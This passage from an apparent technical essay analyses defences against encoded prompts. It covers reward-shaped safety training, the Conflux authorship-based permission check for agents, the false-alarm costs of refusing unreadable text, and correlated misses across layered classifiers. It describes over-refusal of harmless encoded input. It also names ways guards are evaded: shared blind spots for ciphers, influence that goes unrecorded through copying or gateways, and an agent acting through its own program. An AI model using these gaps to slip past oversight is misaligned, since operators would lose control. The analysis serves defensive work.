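The reward is a response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. For example, a detailed answer to a risky question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, giving a reward of 0.18. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.6, and a bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the overview. Severe violations score zero for safety, so their reward is zero however helpful they are.

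OpenAI trained all its GPT-5 models this way. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on clearly malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Yuan's team also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, safety improved on requests with unclear intent but stayed about the same on clearly malicious ones, which suggests that part of GPT-5's gain had other causes.

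The remaining failures were milder too. Among the unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. So a model that misjudges an unusual prompt, such as an encoded one, may still hold back the most dangerous details.

But Yuan and colleagues don't report separate results for encoded prompts. The method should help when the prompt is encoded and the answer is plain, because the model can apply what it learned about plain answers. If the answer is also encoded, training will have taught the model to hold back only if the grading models could read such answers.

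*G* doesn't apply neatly here, because each new target model comes with new safety training. A developer can instead apply the same safety-training recipe to successive models and check whether the share of unsafe answers rises in the encodings that only the newer models can read.

### Limiting what an agent may do

An agent can do harm by sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment, and a system can restrict such actions without interpreting any text. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) bases the restriction on who wrote the text. Its system records every person or other agent whose information has reached the model. Before each action, it checks the organisation's existing list of permissions and allows the action only if every one of them is permitted to perform it.

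For example, Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event. She has permission to create events, so the agent creates it. If the agent has also read a document from outside the organisation, the document's author counts as an influence. That author has no permission to create events, so the system blocks the action. It does this whether or not the document contained a hidden instruction, and whether that instruction was in English, base64 or Yoruba.

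The paper argues that a defence needs information of this kind. Its first proposition concerns deterministic defences that rely only on the user's request and on "model-level" information, meaning whatever the model represents or produces. If the model may behave as badly as possible, no such defence can guarantee that it will block every unauthorised action. The proof compares two cases in which the model sees exactly the same text, written by an authorised colleague in one case and by an adversary in the other. The defence has the same information both times, so it has to make the same decision. If it allows the action, the adversary succeeds, and if it refuses, it blocks the colleague.

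The proof shows that a defence without information on authorship can't stop all unauthorised actions and still allow the authorised ones. A better decoder or probe wouldn't change this, because the text is identical whether or not the action is authorised. Taken literally, the proposition has an exception, since a defence that refuses every action lets no unauthorised ones through, but the paper notes elsewhere that such a defence completes no tasks.

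Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their own rule does prevent unauthorised actions, under five assumptions:

1. Every action passes through the check.
2. The records include everyone who influenced the model or the action.
3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The system checks permissions again at the moment of the action, and the action it carries out is the one it approved.
5. The list of influences is complete enough to contain at least one person and nobody unknown.

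The second is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists only her as the author, the stranger's influence is lost from the record. An adversary's influence also goes unrecorded if they control a gateway that selects which of other people's messages reach the agent, because they wrote none of those messages.

The rule also gets stricter the more an agent reads, because each new author's text can only remove permissions. An agent that has opened a public web page can do only what the page's author may do, which in most organisations is nothing. The agent can sometimes avoid this by acting first, for example by creating Ava's event before opening the page, but not when the action depends on the page's content. The paper makes no claim about how many legitimate tasks could still be completed under the rule. Its benchmark runs involved only reading,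 so there is no experimental evidence yet that the rule stops harmful actions.

For unauthorised actions, *G* should be close to zero at high coverage. The rule doesn't depend on how many encodings the target model can read. Coverage could still fall if a more capable agent bypassed the check, for instance by acting through a program it had written.

Conflux offers almost no protection against harmful information. If a user asks in cipher for dangerous instructions, the user is the only influence on the answer and is allowed to ask questions. The theorem also doesn't cover messages. The system can look up who may make a payment, but instructions are dangerous because of their content, so somebody or something has to read them. Permissions can help a little. For example, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* mentions special access for vetted researchers. But a system still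 has to recognise a restricted topic before it can check whether the user has access to it.

### Refusing what the guard cannot read

The simplest response to an unreadable prompt is to refuse it, and some deployed filters partly do this. The same help page's warning about base64 and hexadecimal also covers git commit hashes, and the page advises users to explain why they are including such text. In the April 2026 ROT13 test, Opus 4.6's filter paused the chat. Sweigart then switched to the older Sonnet 4, which didn't answer either.

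Hashes show why this approach causes so many false alarms. A git commit hash is a string, usually 40 hexadecimal symbols long, that identifies one version of a piece of software. Git computes it from that version's contents, and nobody can decode it because it contains no message. Programmers often paste hashes into chats. A guard could convert the 40 symbols to 20 bytes and check whether they form readable text, but it could not rule out a second layer of encoding.

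A filter based on appearance can also miss encoded text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem tested one that blocks text with high perplexity, which a language model predicts poorly. The filter cut GPT-4o's success at deciphering harmless letter-shifted text from 90% to 10%. But it let through nearly all the Morse code, both harmful and harmless, presumably because long runs of dots and dashes are easy to predict.

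Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 20,000 contain harmless encoded text and 20 contain harmful encoded text. Blocking all encoded text would stop the 20 harmful prompts and the 20,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 harmless prompts for every harmful one. The operator would refuse 2% of all traffic, about 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system.

Decoding prompts first reduces the number of false alarms per harmful prompt caught. Suppose a separate decoder restores 95% of the harmless encoded prompts but only half of the harmful ones, because people sending harmful prompts choose harder encodings. The guard judges the restored prompts as usual and refuses the rest. Those refusals include 1,000 false alarms and 10 catches, or 100 false alarms per catch. Sending the unreadable prompts to a slower and more capable guard would reduce that ratio further.

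The ratio also depends on the product. A customer-service chatbot for a toll road has little reason to receive base64. If only 20 harmless prompts in a million were encoded, the operator would face one false alarm per catch and could ask those customers to write in plain text. The operator of a coding assistant can't do that. Operators also shouldn't refuse languages the guard can't read, since someone who speaks only Yoruba can't rewrite a prompt in English.

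The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the harm at stake. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 as a "safety margin". It set a wider margin than for earlier models to be more confident of catching dangerous requests.

The definition of coverage used so far counts an encoding as handled only if the guard also lets harmless prompts through. A guard that refuses everything unreadable therefore has no coverage, and its *G* is zero by definition. The operator should track the share of harmful prompts blocked separately from the number of false alarms. The share blocked stays high as models improve, as long as the guard can detect input it can't read. False alarms will probably increase, because people send more encoded text once models can read it. If harmless encoded traffic doubled in a year while harmful traffic stayed the same, there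 would be 2,000 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught.

### Layers that fail together

Operators usually combine several of these defences. Sharma's team measured how much each added layer helped, using a sample of prompts from people trying to defeat the first, overly strict version of the classifiers. Harmful answers got through in about 14% of cases with only the model's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

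It is tempting to predict such results by multiplying. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But guards often miss the same things. If their miss rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

| Correlation | Share missed by both guards |
|---|---|
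| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With a correlation of one half, the second guard removes less than half of the first guard's misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would remove if their misses were independent. Encodings are a source of correlation because two guards built on similar small models will tend to be unable to read the same ciphers. An input filter and an output filter will also both fail if the prompt and the answer use an encoding that neither can read.

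Layers that use different information should fail together less often. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their probe and two separate classifiers gave to adversarial exchanges. The two classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also let fewer harmful answers through than averaging the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The team chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe had learned from the same kind of training data as the classifiers, so its scores probably differed because it used the target model's activations.

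The formula assumes that every guard checks every exchange and that any one of them can block it. In a cascade, the second guard checks only what the first flags, so anything the first misses gets through. If each guard independently misses 10% of harmful exchanges and both must flag an exchange to block it, the cascade misses 19%. Cascades save money, but they are safe only if the first guard flags nearly everything harmful, which also produces many false alarms for the second to clear. If the first guard can't read an encoding, harmful exchanges that use it may never reach the second guard, however good that guard is.

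Anthropic's list of safeguards for Fable 5 also includes offline monitoring, which examines exchanges afterwards. Because no user is waiting, the monitor can spend minutes on a cipher that a guard has to judge in a fraction of a second. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can reveal an encoding that every faster layer missed, so the next update can come sooner.

To measure the layers' combined protection, an operator should run the same encoded test prompts through all of them and count, for each encoding, the prompts that every layer misses. The operator should also count the harmless prompts that at least one layer refuses. If three independent layers each refuse 0.05% of harmless prompts, together they refuse almost 0.15%, and adding a rule that refuses all encoded text would raise that figure far more than the three layers do.
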